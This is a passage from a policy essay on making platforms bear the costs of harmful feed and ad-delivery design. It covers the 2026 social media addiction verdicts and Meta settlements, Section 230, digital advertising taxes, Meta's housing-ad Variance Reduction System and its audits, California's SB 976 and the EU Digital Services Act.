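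Making companies pay too much is also a problem. A company pays for the harm a feature does but usually can't charge for its benefits to other people, so an excessive charge may lead it to drop a feature that did more good than harm. And if the charge comes many years later, the executives who chose the design may have left.

### The Los Angeles verdict

These problems arose in the first of the recent American lawsuits over social media addiction to reach a jury. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old whom the court identified as KGM and by her first name, Kaley, said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that it had worsened her mental health. She sued Meta, YouTube's owner Google, TikTok and Snap in 2023. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial.

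In March 2026 the jury found that Meta and YouTube had been negligent and that their negligence was a substantial factor in harming her. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026), the jury awarded $3 million in compensation and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. It assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube, so Meta's share is $4.2 million and YouTube's is $1.8 million.

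By the formula above, an award of twice the plaintiff's loss makes a company pay for the whole harm only if half of the people it injures win one. The real share is probably much lower, since most injured people never sue.

Meta replied that teenagers' mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app". This is a fair point about the evidence in general, but the jury did not have to find that Instagram was the only cause. Sonia Livingstone, who studies children's use of digital media at the London School of Economics, says in Education Week's *Judge Orders Meta to Build New Child Safeguards* (2026) that the evidence against each design feature is weaker when researchers test it alone, because the features affect children in combination. If so, a jury may be right that a product did harm even when nobody knows which part the company should change.

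In June, the trial judge, Carolyn Kuhl, refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Meta appealed in July, and YouTube followed less than a week later, as KIRO 7's *YouTube joins Meta in appealing a jury verdict* reports.

### Section 230 and claims about design

Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act of 1996 generally prevents courts from holding online services liable for what their users post. Kaley's lawyers therefore sued over how the companies had built their products, including features such as infinite scroll and autoplay. They treated a feed much like a car with a design defect. Kuhl let the case go to trial because she considered the claims to be about product design, not speech.

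Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026) argues that a platform's design can't be separated from its content. If every post on Instagram were a video of paint drying, the app would still have infinite scroll, autoplay and recommendations, but nobody would become addicted to it. On this view, the features do harm only through the content they deliver, so a lawsuit about the features is really about the content. Techdirt also quotes the law professor Eric Goldman, who says that a platform's configuration is an editorial decision about how to present other people's posts, and calls the line between design and publication "illusory".

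The paint-drying example shows that the content is necessary for the harm, but the design can be necessary too. A car with bad brakes does no damage on an empty road, but its brakes are still defective. Piccardi and colleagues held the available posts fixed and changed only their order, and this changed how people felt about the opposing party.

Goldman's objection is harder to answer because it concerns law rather than causation. Choosing which posts a person sees does resemble an editor's work, but sending a notification at 3 a.m. resembles it much less. A court could plausibly protect the choice of posts and not the notification, but it would have to rule on each feature separately.

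Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, a federal judge in Oakland, California, has taken roughly this approach in the thousands of similar lawsuits she manages from individuals, school districts and states. She let many of the claims proceed, but ruled that Section 230 bars those that target a platform's role as a publisher. She called this "a fairly significant limitation". Meta and TikTok appealed without waiting for a final judgment.

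Meta and other technology companies lost their appeals on 10 August 2026. In *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 is a defence against liability and doesn't give companies a right to avoid being sued. The court therefore had no power to hear the appeals before a final judgment, after which the companies can raise the defence again. That month, 3,137 youth social media cases were pending in federal courts (Hamit, 2026, *US appeals court dismisses Meta, TikTok appeals in youth social media lawsuits*), and about 3,300 more were in a combined proceeding in California's state courts (Novak Jones, *US court rules Meta, other tech companies must face thousands of lawsuits*).

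The ruling lets these cases continue but does not settle whether Section 230 protects infinite scroll or ranking algorithms. A later court could still decide that it does and overturn verdicts that rest on those features.

### The cost for small services and for speech

Even a company that would eventually win now has to pay lawyers for longer. In *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, Cope (2026), of the digital rights group the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), objects that the decision makes it harder for services "big and small" to have a case dismissed early. The statute bars both liability and the bringing of a "cause of action" that is inconsistent with it. EFF takes the ban on bringing a case to mean that companies should not have to go through the lawsuit at all, but the judges thought the two phrases probably meant the same thing.

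If it cost $1 million to defend a case to judgment, Meta would barely notice, but the owner of a small forum would have to settle or close, even if the claim was weak. Techdirt points out that every forum has some sorting rule, even if it is only "newest first", and that search engines rank results and email providers filter spam. If people can sue over all of these designs, many more services are at risk than those that tune feeds for engagement. Large companies might even benefit if smaller rivals can't afford the risk.

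Liability can also affect what people can say. A platform that fears a lawsuit over eating disorders can remove every post on the subject, including those from people who are recovering. It would lose little by doing so, even though its users might lose a great deal. Both concerns are reasons to limit such claims, for instance to those against large companies or those about features that don't depend on the subject of a post, but neither shows that Meta's design was harmless.

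### What New Mexico asked for and what it got

New Mexico sued Meta over the same platforms and won twice in 2026. In March a jury ordered the company to pay $375 million for misleading consumers about the safety of Facebook and Instagram. A blog post, rawveg's *Meta Pays 567 Million Dollars* (2026), breaks the sum down into the legal maximum of $5,000 for each of about 75,000 violations. If that is right, the sum depended on how the jury counted violations rather than on an estimate of the damage.

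In the second phase, which had no jury, Judge Bryan Biedscheid had to decide whether Meta's platforms were a public nuisance, a claim that states have traditionally used against people who block roads or pollute rivers. Meta argued that it had not interfered with any public right, such as access to air or water. Biedscheid ruled against it on 6 August. *Meta ordered to pay $567 million in New Mexico* (Hay, Knauth and Novak Jones, 2026) quotes his comparison of the platforms to a factory whose pollution does not stay on its own land. He wrote that the harm also burdens families, schools, hospitals and the police.

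This is close to Pigou's account of factory smoke, and it has a practical advantage over Kaley's claim because the state can sue over the harm to its population without proving which teenagers the platforms injured. Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, including $420 million for treatment. The jury's award brings the total to $942 million, according to KANW's *New Mexico attorney general lauds ‘historic’ victory over Meta despite antiquated laws* (2026).

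The state had also wanted the court to redesign the product. Biedscheid granted some of this, in a decree that lasts five years.

| Subject | Decision |
|---|---|
| Ranking algorithms, infinite scroll and autoplay | No change ordered |
| Age checks | Meta must improve its tools for estimating age, but need not adopt the stricter verification the state wanted |
| Time | No more than 90 hours a month for users under 18 |
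| Notifications | None for minors overnight or during school hours |
| Like counts | Hidden by default on minors' accounts |
| Contact | Adults can't message minors they have no connection with |
| Chatbots | No romantic or sexualised conversations with children |
| Oversight | Public progress reports to the court twice a year |

Biedscheid left the algorithms, infinite scroll and autoplay alone because forcing Meta to change them could violate its First Amendment right to free speech, conflict with Section 230 and put it at a disadvantage to rivals that use the same features. Yet he had rejected Section 230 as a defence against the nuisance claim, because that claim concerned Meta's features and not its users' posts. So Meta has to pay for harm from its platforms' design but can keep the parts that the state had most directly attacked.

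Hiding like counts and blocking notifications are design measures, so the blog post goes too far in concluding that he ordered no change to the design. But these measures leave the feed's objective unchanged. Within the limit of ninety hours a month, or three hours a day, the system can still show whatever keeps a teenager watching.

Sophia Choukas-Bradley, a psychologist at the University of Pittsburgh, told the Associated Press that the omitted features had played a very important part in problematic use. She supported hiding the like counts. Meta said it would appeal. It had argued earlier that many of the state's demands were impossible to meet and might force it to leave New Mexico. Education Week noted that the order set no deadline for the changes.

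### A settlement with design changes

Three weeks later, Meta accepted broader limits in settlements with almost every state. It was on trial in Oakland against 29 states at the time, and the head of Instagram had begun to testify. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) puts the main agreement, with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, at up to $17.1 billion. A separate deal with Texas brings the total to about $18 billion.

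Meta will limit teenagers to two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram combined, unless a parent raises the limit, and block their access between midnight and 6 a.m. It will also hide like counts and stop notifications during school hours. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company also agreed to stronger age checks and to content controls for material on eating disorders and self-harm. Young users will also be able to choose a feed that isn't personalised (Schulze, 2026). Only this last measure replaces the ranking, and only for users who choose it.

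PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) reports that the court entered the judgment on 26 August and gave Meta six months to make the product changes. That puts the deadline in late February 2027, and nobody can yet measure the effect. Some teenagers may switch to TikTok when they reach the limit, much as drivers kept out of Leonia might have gone through the next town.

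The settlement addresses this problem by making part of Meta's payment depend on what its competitors do. Meta will pay about $12.7 billion over ten years regardless. Scientific American reports that Meta will pay another $5.3 billion only if TikTok and YouTube accept one-hour daily limits, a night-time mode and age verification, and match the payment. News From The States reports that Meta will tighten its own limits on the same condition.

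This gives the states a large financial reason to pursue Meta's rivals. It also suits Meta, because a safer design costs a company less when its competitors must adopt it too. But if the rivals refuse, Meta saves $5.3 billion and keeps the looser limit, so the most protective version of the deal depends on two companies that didn't sign it.

### How large the payments are

Meta's revenue in 2025 was $201 billion, or about $550 million a day. Its share of the Los Angeles award was equal to 11 minutes of that revenue.

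| Case | Meta's payment | Share of 2025 revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles verdict | $4.2 million | 0.002% |
| New Mexico, child safety | $942 million | 0.5% |
| Settlement with the states, guaranteed part | $12.7 billion over ten years | 0.6% a year |
| Settlement with the states, if rivals join | $18 billion over ten years | 0.9% a year |
| New Mexico, privacy and hate speech | $25 billion | 12% |

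The penalty in the last row is from a separate case. A New Mexico judge imposed it in October 2026 after a jury found that Meta had misled Facebook users about their privacy and its handling of hate speech, according to The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026). Meta said it would appeal. If the penalty is upheld, it will make false statements very expensive, but a company can avoid that kind of liability by describing its product honestly, without changing the product.

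These percentages make the child-safety payments look smaller than they are, because Meta earns only a small part of its revenue from American teenagers. The payments are a larger share of what Meta could gain by keeping those teenagers online for longer.

They also show that courts and negotiators are far from agreeing on a price for the harm. The settlement is worth $353 million to Virginia, which has about four times as many people as New Mexico. Per resident, New Mexico's judgments are worth around 11 times as much, though Meta is contesting them and they cover somewhat different claims. Florida's attorney general, who rejected the settlement, called it "peanuts". Ars Technica's *Meta can't stop states' $1.4 trillion lawsuit from going to trial* (2026) reports that Meta claimed in July that the states' demands came to over $1.4 trillion, but Meta had an interest in making the demands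 look unreasonable.

The size of a payment also matters less than what the payment depends on. Meta owes the guaranteed $12.7 billion whether its next feed is better or worse, so the payment alone does not reward a safer design. The court-enforced limits and the prospect of further lawsuits can change what Meta does.

The potential liability is large. Morris, in *Meta reportedly paid 2 teens a combined $7 million*, cites Bloomberg's count of about 9,800 pending injury cases against the four largest companies, roughly 2,000 of them from school districts. Other settlements with individuals ranged from $2 million to $2.5 million. If each of the remaining 7,800 cases settled for $2 million, the companies would owe about $15.6 billion in total. The actual total could be lower, because lawyers and judges pick the early cases as tests, and many of the others may be weaker.

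Only one Los Angeles case has reached a verdict. In the next case, the plaintiff settled with three companies and dropped her claims against Meta. Two more teenagers then settled with all four companies, with Snap settling on 2 November, two days before opening statements. The next trials should begin in March 2027, according to *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (Novak Jones, 2026).

These settlements still cost the companies money, but everyone else can learn less from them than from a trial. The Straits Times' *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta* (2026) notes that settling keeps executives off the witness stand and internal documents out of public view. Without a verdict, engineers also don't find out which feature a jury would have blamed.

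### Product liability for software in Europe

The European Union is making some claims of this kind easier to prove. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It explicitly counts software as a product, including AI systems and online programs, but exempts free and open-source software that developers supply outside a business.

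Liability under the directive is strict, so the injured person has to show only that the product was defective and caused her damage. Kaley, by contrast, had to show that the company was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect or a causal link is likely, the court presumes it, and the company has to rebut the presumption. The manufacturer also remains responsible for defects caused by updates under its control, which matters for a feed that changes every week.

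The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. A teenager with diagnosed depression might therefore have a claim, but poorly paid drivers, residents living with traffic noise and voters who have become more hostile to one another would not. The directive also does not count information as a product, so European courts may face a version of the argument about paint drying. They have not yet had to decide whether a feed that works as its maker intended can be defective.

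### Taxes on digital advertising

A government can tax a company without proving that a particular design injured a particular person. In *A Tax That Could Fix Big Tech* (2019), the economist Paul Romer proposed taxing revenue from targeted digital advertising at a rate that rises with a company's size. He hoped this would push companies towards subscriptions and discourage them from growing by buying rivals. *The Urgent Need to Tax Digital Advertising* (2024), by the MIT economists Acemoglu and Johnson, proposed a simpler and heavier tax of 50% on a company's digital advertising revenue above $500 million a year.

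The exemption protects small firms. A company with $700 million of such revenue would pay 14% of it ($100 million), while the largest platforms would pay close to half of theirs.

Suppose a large platform earns $60 a year per user from advertising and could earn $40 from subscriptions. Without a tax, it chooses advertising. A 50% tax on advertising revenue leaves it with $30, so it switches to subscriptions. Any rate above a third would be enough, but if subscriptions brought in only $20, the rate would have to exceed two thirds.

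If the company keeps its advertising, the tax changes its ranking much less. In the earlier example of the feed, taking half of the profit at every setting doesn't change which setting is most profitable. The tax can still discourage spending on engagement. A company might pay $60 million for a system that would raise its advertising revenue by $100 million, but not if it could keep only $50 million of that. It would also reject a $60 million improvement to the quality of its feed that raised revenue by the same amount.

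The main weakness of the proposed advertising taxes is that platforms with equal revenue would pay the same whether their feeds were calm or provocative. A tax on the harm itself would reward calmer feeds, but the government would need a measure of harm that platforms couldn't game. An advertising tax also misses harm from products without ads, such as a subscription chatbot that makes its users dependent on it. The shift to subscriptions could shut out people who can't afford them.

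Platforms may also pass the tax on to advertisers, including small businesses. In 2021 Maryland became the first American state to adopt a digital advertising tax, and it tried to stop companies from adding the tax as a separate charge on their customers' bills. A federal appeals court struck down the ban in 2025 because it restricted the companies' speech. Maryland's rates run from 2.5% to 10%, depending on a company's worldwide revenue. Even at 10%, the platform in the example would keep $54 per user from advertising and have no reason to switch to subscriptions at $40.

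## Requiring safer design by law, and giving the public a say in objectives

Damages and taxes change what a design costs a company but let the company choose the design. Legislators, regulators and courts can instead require the company to adopt a particular design measure.

In the earlier invented example of a feed, a company that bears none of the harm sets the weight on engagement, w, at 1 and causes harm of 4. If the law caps w at 5/9, the harm falls to 1.23, the same as when the company had to pay for all of it. But to set that cap, legislators have to work out the best weight themselves, which a company that paid for the harm would have a reason to do. A company under a cap also has no reason to do more than the law requires, so it would still refuse a filter that halved the harm. If the law required the filter but set no cap, the company would keep w at 1 and the harm would fall only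 to 2.

An unwilling deployer may also do less than lawmakers intended. If the cap covers only the weight on replies, the company can raise the weight on reshares. It can also use a weaker version of the measure where the law doesn't apply, or change the figures that regulators see. A settlement over Meta's housing ads shows how far such a duty can work, because it set numerical targets and outside researchers could test the result by buying ads.

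### Housing and job ads that reached skewed audiences

An advertiser on Facebook chooses a target audience, but Facebook decides which members of that audience see the ad. For *Discrimination through Optimization* (2019), Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues bought ads for different jobs and gave them all the same target audience. In the most extreme cases, the audience reached was 90% male and 72% white for lumber industry jobs, 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75% Black for jobs at taxi companies.

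The researchers had not asked for any of this. Part of the cause was Facebook's prediction of who would respond to each ad. When the researchers made the pictures in some ads too faint for people to see but detectable by software, the audiences were still skewed according to what the pictures showed.

The Department of Housing and Urban Development charged Facebook (now Meta) over its housing ads in March 2019. The case ended in June 2022 with the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), in which Meta denied any wrongdoing. Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, which the Justice Department notes was the maximum under the Fair Housing Act at the time. Meta took in that much every 18 seconds in 2025. The penalty alone gave the company almost no reason to change, so the settlement's effect depended on the design changes it required. Meta had to stop using a tool that found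 people similar to an advertiser's existing customers, and build a new system to even out who saw housing ads.

### How the Variance Reduction System works

Whenever Meta has space for an ad, it holds an auction among the advertisers who want to reach that person. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that decides the winner:

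total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that the person will do what the advertiser wants, such as click. Advertisers usually set a budget and let Meta bid for them.

In an invented example, an ad for a flat has a bid of 2 and a quality score of 0.01. The system predicts that 3% of women and 2% of men would click on it. Its total value is the bid times the predicted click rate, plus the quality score, which comes to 0.07 for a woman and 0.05 for a man. If the best rival ad is worth 0.06 for everyone, only women see the ad for the flat, even though the predicted click rates differ by just one percentage point.

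The Variance Reduction System (VRS) compares the people who see an ad with those who could have seen it. The eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's criteria and has seen at least one ad of any kind on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. Let Eᵍ be group g's share of all the ads shown to the eligible audience in that time, so people who use the platforms more count for more. Let Dᵍ be the group's share of this ad's impressions, where an impression is one showing of the ad. Then

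variance = ½ × Σ |Eᵍ − Dᵍ|

If men make up 45% of the eligible audience by this measure but get 60% of the impressions, the variance is ½ × (0.15 + 0.15) = 0.15. Meta would have to move 15% of all impressions from men to women to match the eligible audience.

Meta calculates variance separately for sex and race. It takes users' sex from their profiles. It doesn't ask about race, so it estimates race from surnames and home areas. Austin (2023) says in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* that Meta combines this method with techniques to protect individuals' privacy.

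Once an ad has reached enough people, the system starts multiplying its bids by a number that raises or lowers its chance of winning. In the example, a multiplier of 1.3 would raise the flat's total value for a man to 0.062, which beats the rival. The software that picks the multiplier receives the latest variance and a numerical summary of the viewer, but not the viewer's sex or race. It predicts whether a higher or lower bid would bring the ad's audience closer to the eligible one.

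### The targets and the reviewer's results

In January 2023 the Justice Department and Meta agreed on targets for the system. For example, variance by sex had to be 10% or less for 90.2% of housing ads with at least 300 impressions. Guidehouse, an outside consulting firm, checked the results every four months, and its *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) covers May to August 2024.

| Variance | Target, at least 300 impressions | Result | Target, over 1,000 impressions | Result |
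|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% or less | 90.2% | 93.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% or less | 78.3% | 86.3% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, 10% or less | 80.1% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, 5% or less | 56.8% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta met every target. Some margins were narrower in another period, when Guidehouse found that 81.3% of ads met the 10% limit for estimated race, against a target of 80.1%.

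Guidehouse's figures matched Meta's exactly, but Guidehouse calculated variance from totals that Meta supplied for each ad, so the match shows only that Meta's arithmetic was correct, not that the totals were. Guidehouse also tested Meta's methods on invented data. It found that the results were sensitive to how certain Meta had to be before assigning a user to a race, and that Meta left out some impressions, such as those shown to people whose location it didn't know. It judged Meta's threshold reasonable and the omissions too small to affect compliance.

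Imana and colleagues tested the system without Meta's help. They ran 36 pairs of identical ads for things like a hair product, golf and university courses, spending $20 on each ad. They labelled one ad in each pair as a housing ad, which switches the system on, and left the other unlabelled. In all 18 pairs used to study race, variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. Variance by sex changed less because most of the ads were already below 5%.

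Imana and colleagues could not see the eligible shares that Meta uses, so they estimated them from the average audience of the ads with the system on. This was bound to make those ads look closer to the target. But it can't explain why ads for hair products and golf, which had quite different audiences without the system, had similar audiences with it. Meta worked on the quantity the settlement specified, whatever it thought of that measure.

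### What Meta could do within the targets

The settlement's targets are based on impressions, not on how many people see an ad. Imana and colleagues point out that an ad shown once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman would have no variance by sex. The settlement also doesn't require Meta to show an ad to more people. Meta can therefore meet the targets by levelling down, showing the ad less often to the group that saw it more and no more often to anyone else.

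Something like this happened in the tests, where turning the system on meant that ads reached 9.8% fewer people on average and reaching a thousand people cost 12% more. In four of six comparisons for the hair product, both groups saw less of the ad. A landlord with a fixed budget would reach fewer possible tenants. The test advertisers had the same $20 budget either way, so Meta could collect as much money for a less effective ad. If that is typical, Meta met its legal duty largely at its advertisers' expense and has little financial reason to look for a cheaper method.

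A cheaper method seems possible. Imana and colleagues divided the same $20 equally among four campaigns, aimed at Black women, Black men, white women and white men, and compared them with a single campaign under Meta's system. In the great majority of tests, the divided budget reached more people of each sex and race. *Into the Unknown* (2026) notes that platforms don't let American advertisers select people by demographic group for housing, credit or job ads, so advertisers can't divide these budgets themselves. Meta could do it for them using its own estimates. But balancing age, disability and national origin as well might take dozens of campaigns, which would be harder to manage.

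The settlement also lets Meta choose which ads exceed the limit. Suppose 19% of ads may do so. If Meta picked them at random, they would account for about 19% of impressions. But a few large campaigns get most of the impressions, so if Meta picked the largest 19%, they would account for almost 79%. Imana and colleagues estimated the 79% figure from nearly 33,000 political ads, since the figures for housing ads aren't public. They did not find that Meta had picked the largest ads. They recommend separate targets for large and small advertisers, which would prevent this.

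The clearest sign of a weaker measure comes from job and credit ads, which the settlement doesn't cover. Meta voluntarily extended the system to them in 2023. When Imana and colleagues ran the hair product ad without a label, 60% to 65% of its audience was Black. That share fell to 43% to 44% when the ad was labelled as a housing ad, close to the estimated target of 42%, but only to 55% to 60% when it was labelled as a job or credit ad. Meta had the same technology in each case, but the ad's audience changed much less where the law set no target. This was one ad tested on three audiences, so it can't show how large the difference is in general. Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, adds that the system addresses only race and sex, not other characteristics such as disability.

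### When the legal duty runs out

The settlement had a four-year term. When the U.S. Department of Justice announced the targets in 2023, it said the court would oversee Meta's compliance until 27 June 2026. A month before that date, *Into the Unknown* described the system as operating for housing, credit and job ads. Unless the parties extended the agreement, its targets and reviews ended with its term, and any further use of the system for housing and credit ads was voluntary, as it already was for job ads.

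The Fair Housing Act still applies, but its use against unintentional discrimination by an algorithm depends partly on disparate impact, the rule that a practice can be illegal because it harms one group more than another, whatever its purpose. HUD has proposed to rescind its disparate impact regulation. The New Civil Liberties Alliance's *NCLA Backs HUD's Rescinding Disparate Impact Liability Rule* (2026) supports the proposal, arguing that the Act forbids only intentional discrimination. It acknowledges that the Supreme Court accepted disparate impact claims under the Act in 2015. People could therefore still sue without the regulation, but HUD, which brought the case against Facebook, would have less interest in bringing another.

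A law can thus make a company adopt a safer design it would not have chosen, but the legal duty may not last. If the design costs the company money every year, the company will be tempted to drop it as soon as the duty ends.

### California's limits on personalised feeds for minors

The settlement required a result and let Meta choose how to achieve it, whereas California's Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act (SB 976) restricts the data a feed may use. *A California judge just called your feed a mirror, not free speech* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the provisions that Meta, TikTok and YouTube asked a federal court to block. Platforms need a parent's verifiable consent to give a minor an "addictive feed", meaning one personalised from past behaviour. By default, the law also switches personalisation off and limits a minor's feed to an hour a day. By 2027, platforms must assess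 whether users are minors.

Checking whether a feed uses a child's history is easier than checking whether it harmed her. But a platform can comply with a ban on one input and still optimise for the same objective. It could show all teenagers the posts that get the most replies from everyone, which would not be a personalised feed by this description. Some children would watch less because the posts suit them less well, but the ranking would still favour posts that start arguments. The platform can also work on getting parents to consent.

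Judge Edward Davila refused to block the provisions on 5 August 2026. The companies relied on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court treated platforms' choices about what content to allow as protected speech. Davila agreed that moderation can express a view, for example that posts promoting self-harm are bad. But he called a personalised feed "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests". In his example, a platform recommends cat videos because an algorithm predicts the user will watch them, not because its directors think cats are good.

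The comparison is difficult because people at the company decide what the algorithm predicts and how much each prediction counts. Facebook's decision to give angry reactions no weight, for example, looks like a judgment about which posts deserve attention. If such judgments make a feed expressive, a company could strengthen its free-speech claim by adding a few of them to a formula that mostly predicts engagement. A feed that ranked posts by civility might also get more protection than one designed only to keep people watching.

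Despite these objections, Davila may have been right about the feeds in front of him, because the Supreme Court had left open how the First Amendment applies to feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. But he ruled only that the companies were unlikely to win, so the case could still turn out differently. A day later, free-speech concerns helped persuade the New Mexico judge to leave Meta's algorithms alone. Courts have not settled whether a legislature may regulate what a feed optimises.

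Meta's settlement with most of the states later that month avoids the free-speech question because Meta consented to it. Hunton's *Court Approves Meta Settlement With 29 States* explains that teenagers may choose a non-personalised feed, which will show their connections' posts in chronological order. They will also get a prompt after every 15 minutes of continuous scrolling and be able to turn autoplay off, according to DT Next's *Changes to Facebook, Instagram are key part of Meta's $17B settlement*. California's law instead turns personalisation off by default and lets only a parent turn it on. Many people never change their settings, so the default may matter more than having the option.

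### Europe's duty to assess and reduce risk

The European Union's Digital Services Act (2022) covers more kinds of harm than either of these measures but is less specific about what to do. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess each year whether their services create systemic risks, including risks to elections, public health, children and people's mental well-being. They must then take reasonable, proportionate and effective steps to reduce those risks, which can include changing their ranking systems. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its annual worldwide revenue, or about $12 billion for Meta in 2025.

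A duty of this kind can cover harms to people who don't use the platform, since a risk to an election affects every voter. It also adapts to products legislators didn't foresee. But the deployer has to identify the risks of its own profitable design and propose the remedy. A company that wants to keep its feed can conclude that the risk is small, or choose a measure that sounds reasonable but changes little. The Commission then has to show that the measure was inadequate.

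The Act also requires large platforms to offer at least one version of each recommendation system that doesn't rely on profiling, meaning automated analysis of a person's data. Meta provided such a feed, but in a form that few people would keep using, because Facebook and Instagram went back to the profiled feed when users navigated elsewhere or reopened the app. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, sued, and in October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to make users' choice of feed last.

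The Commission opened cases that covered addictive design against TikTok in February 2024 and against Meta three months later. It resolved a separate case, on TikTok Lite, within months. That app, then available in France and Spain, rewarded users with points for tasks such as watching videos, and in August 2024 TikTok made a binding commitment to withdraw the rewards from the EU. The case on TikTok's main app took longer, reaching a preliminary finding in February 2026 that its infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations breached the Act. The Commission suggested that TikTok phase out infinite scroll, introduce effective breaks and change its recommendations. TikTok disputed the finding. At this stage a company can reply or offer commitments, and the Commission can impose a fine only in a final decision.

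TikTok quickly gave up a new feature in a secondary app but contested changes to its main product. The incentive argument would predict this, though the first case was also simpler. The main case took two years to reach a preliminary finding, and a platform can change its ranking many times in that period.

### Who checks, and who pays the checker

A deployer that controls the evidence can satisfy a regulator without reducing the harm. A class action lawsuit by the Consumer Federation of America alleges that Meta did this with scam ads. Japanese regulators were using Meta's public, searchable ad library to look for scams. *Lawsuit Accuses Meta of Profiting From Widespread Fraud On Its Platforms* (Lennett, 2026) reports the claim that Meta altered the library by removing certain fraudulent ads, then adopted the tactic in other countries. The complaint draws largely on Reuters' reporting about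 internal documents, and no court has ruled on it. Removing a scam ad is good in itself, but if Meta looked hardest for the ads that regulators were likely to find, the regulators' searches would have made the whole platform seem safer than it was. The 2022 settlement relied on the same library to let the public inspect housing ads.

An outside auditor is supposed to prevent this, but companies often choose and pay their own. Meta proposed Guidehouse and paid for its work. The settlement required the Justice Department's consent, barred any reviewer who had already worked for either side on the case, and made the reviewer disclose any other paid work for them in the past five years. But if Meta missed its targets, the reviewer first had to work with the company to fix the problem. The parties could start formal dispute resolution over the targets only after two failed periods in a row, or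 eight months.

The best evidence on auditors who depend on the firms they audit comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. These auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers arranged for auditors to be assigned at random, paid from a central fund and checked by a second measurement. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less.

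The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show whether the source of the money mattered more than the second measurement. A smokestack is also easier to measure than a feed. Still, a regulator could easily copy the fix by having companies pay into a fund and using it to pay auditors the regulator appoints. The Digital Services Act goes less far, requiring large platforms to hire an independent auditor every year at their own expense, with rules against conflicts of interest. Hunton reports that Meta's 2026 settlement with the states gives the company a part in selecting the auditor, whose reports and public summaries will cover the changes for teenagers. In 2026 Illinois passed an audit law for frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models. The value of those audits will also depend on who appoints the auditors and what they can see.

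Outsiders can do some checks themselves. Imana and colleagues spent about $1,440 at most on the 72 ads in their main comparison, which revealed higher costs that Guidehouse could not have found in the data Meta gave it. Korolova, one of the researchers, had also worked on the 2019 study that found the original problem. But test ads can't show how Meta treats its largest advertisers, or why the software makes a particular bid.

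Researchers need data from inside the company to do that. The Digital Services Act lets regulators demand this data, and since October 2025 approved researchers have been able to apply for it to study systemic risks. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. Platforms have legitimate reasons to protect users' privacy and their own trade secrets, but they can also use both as excuses to withhold data. A regulator that decides each request on its merits is better placed than the platform to judge whether such an objection is legitimate.

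### Public control of the objective

Each of these rules lets a company choose the main objective and limits only how the company may pursue it. In *The Means of Prediction* (2025), the economist Maximilian Kasy argues that the people an AI system affects should have democratic control over its objective. His title adapts Marx's "means of production" and refers to the data, computing power, expertise and energy that AI systems need. The people who control these resources decide what a system will maximise, so Kasy sees the central conflict over AI as between them and everyone else, more than between humans and machines.

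Kasy's proposal changes the fourth premise of the incentive argument, that the deployer decides whether to reduce the harm. A law that prescribes a filter takes one decision away from the deployer, while public control would take away the choice of objective, from which the other decisions follow. The deployer could still run the system and might still be paid for it.

The public may be able to help choose a ranking system's objectives without setting the thousands of weights in its formula, which they can't be expected to do. Facebook, for example, tested a stronger and a weaker demotion of posts that users called bad for the world. Choosing between the two took no skill in machine learning, so a randomly selected panel of citizens could have heard the evidence and chosen. Engineers would still decide which options to test, and a panel can't ask for an option that nobody has told it about.

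A vote can also leave an externality in place. Suppose a navigation app could send traffic down a side street, saving 900 drivers $1 each and costing 100 residents $15 each. If all of them vote, the drivers win by 900 to 100, even though the group as a whole loses $600. To protect the residents, the system would need a rule that no majority of drivers can override, such as a limit on traffic in residential streets or a requirement to compensate the losers.

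Companies could also capture the public body, as they sometimes capture regulators. They know more about their systems than anyone else, they have more to gain from each decision than a typical citizen, and they can offer jobs to officials. Meta and the Justice Department negotiated the targets for Meta's housing ads, and people looking for homes were not a party to the negotiations. Choosing panel members at random makes them harder to lobby in advance, but they would still rely on the experts who brief them.

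Public control is most dangerous where the system ranks political speech. A government that could choose the objective of a news feed could rank its critics' posts so low that few people saw them, without banning any. Requiring housing ads to be divided fairly between men and women carries much less of this risk. The case for democratic control is therefore stronger for systems that distribute jobs, loans, traffic or medical care than for news feeds.

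### Letting users choose the ranking

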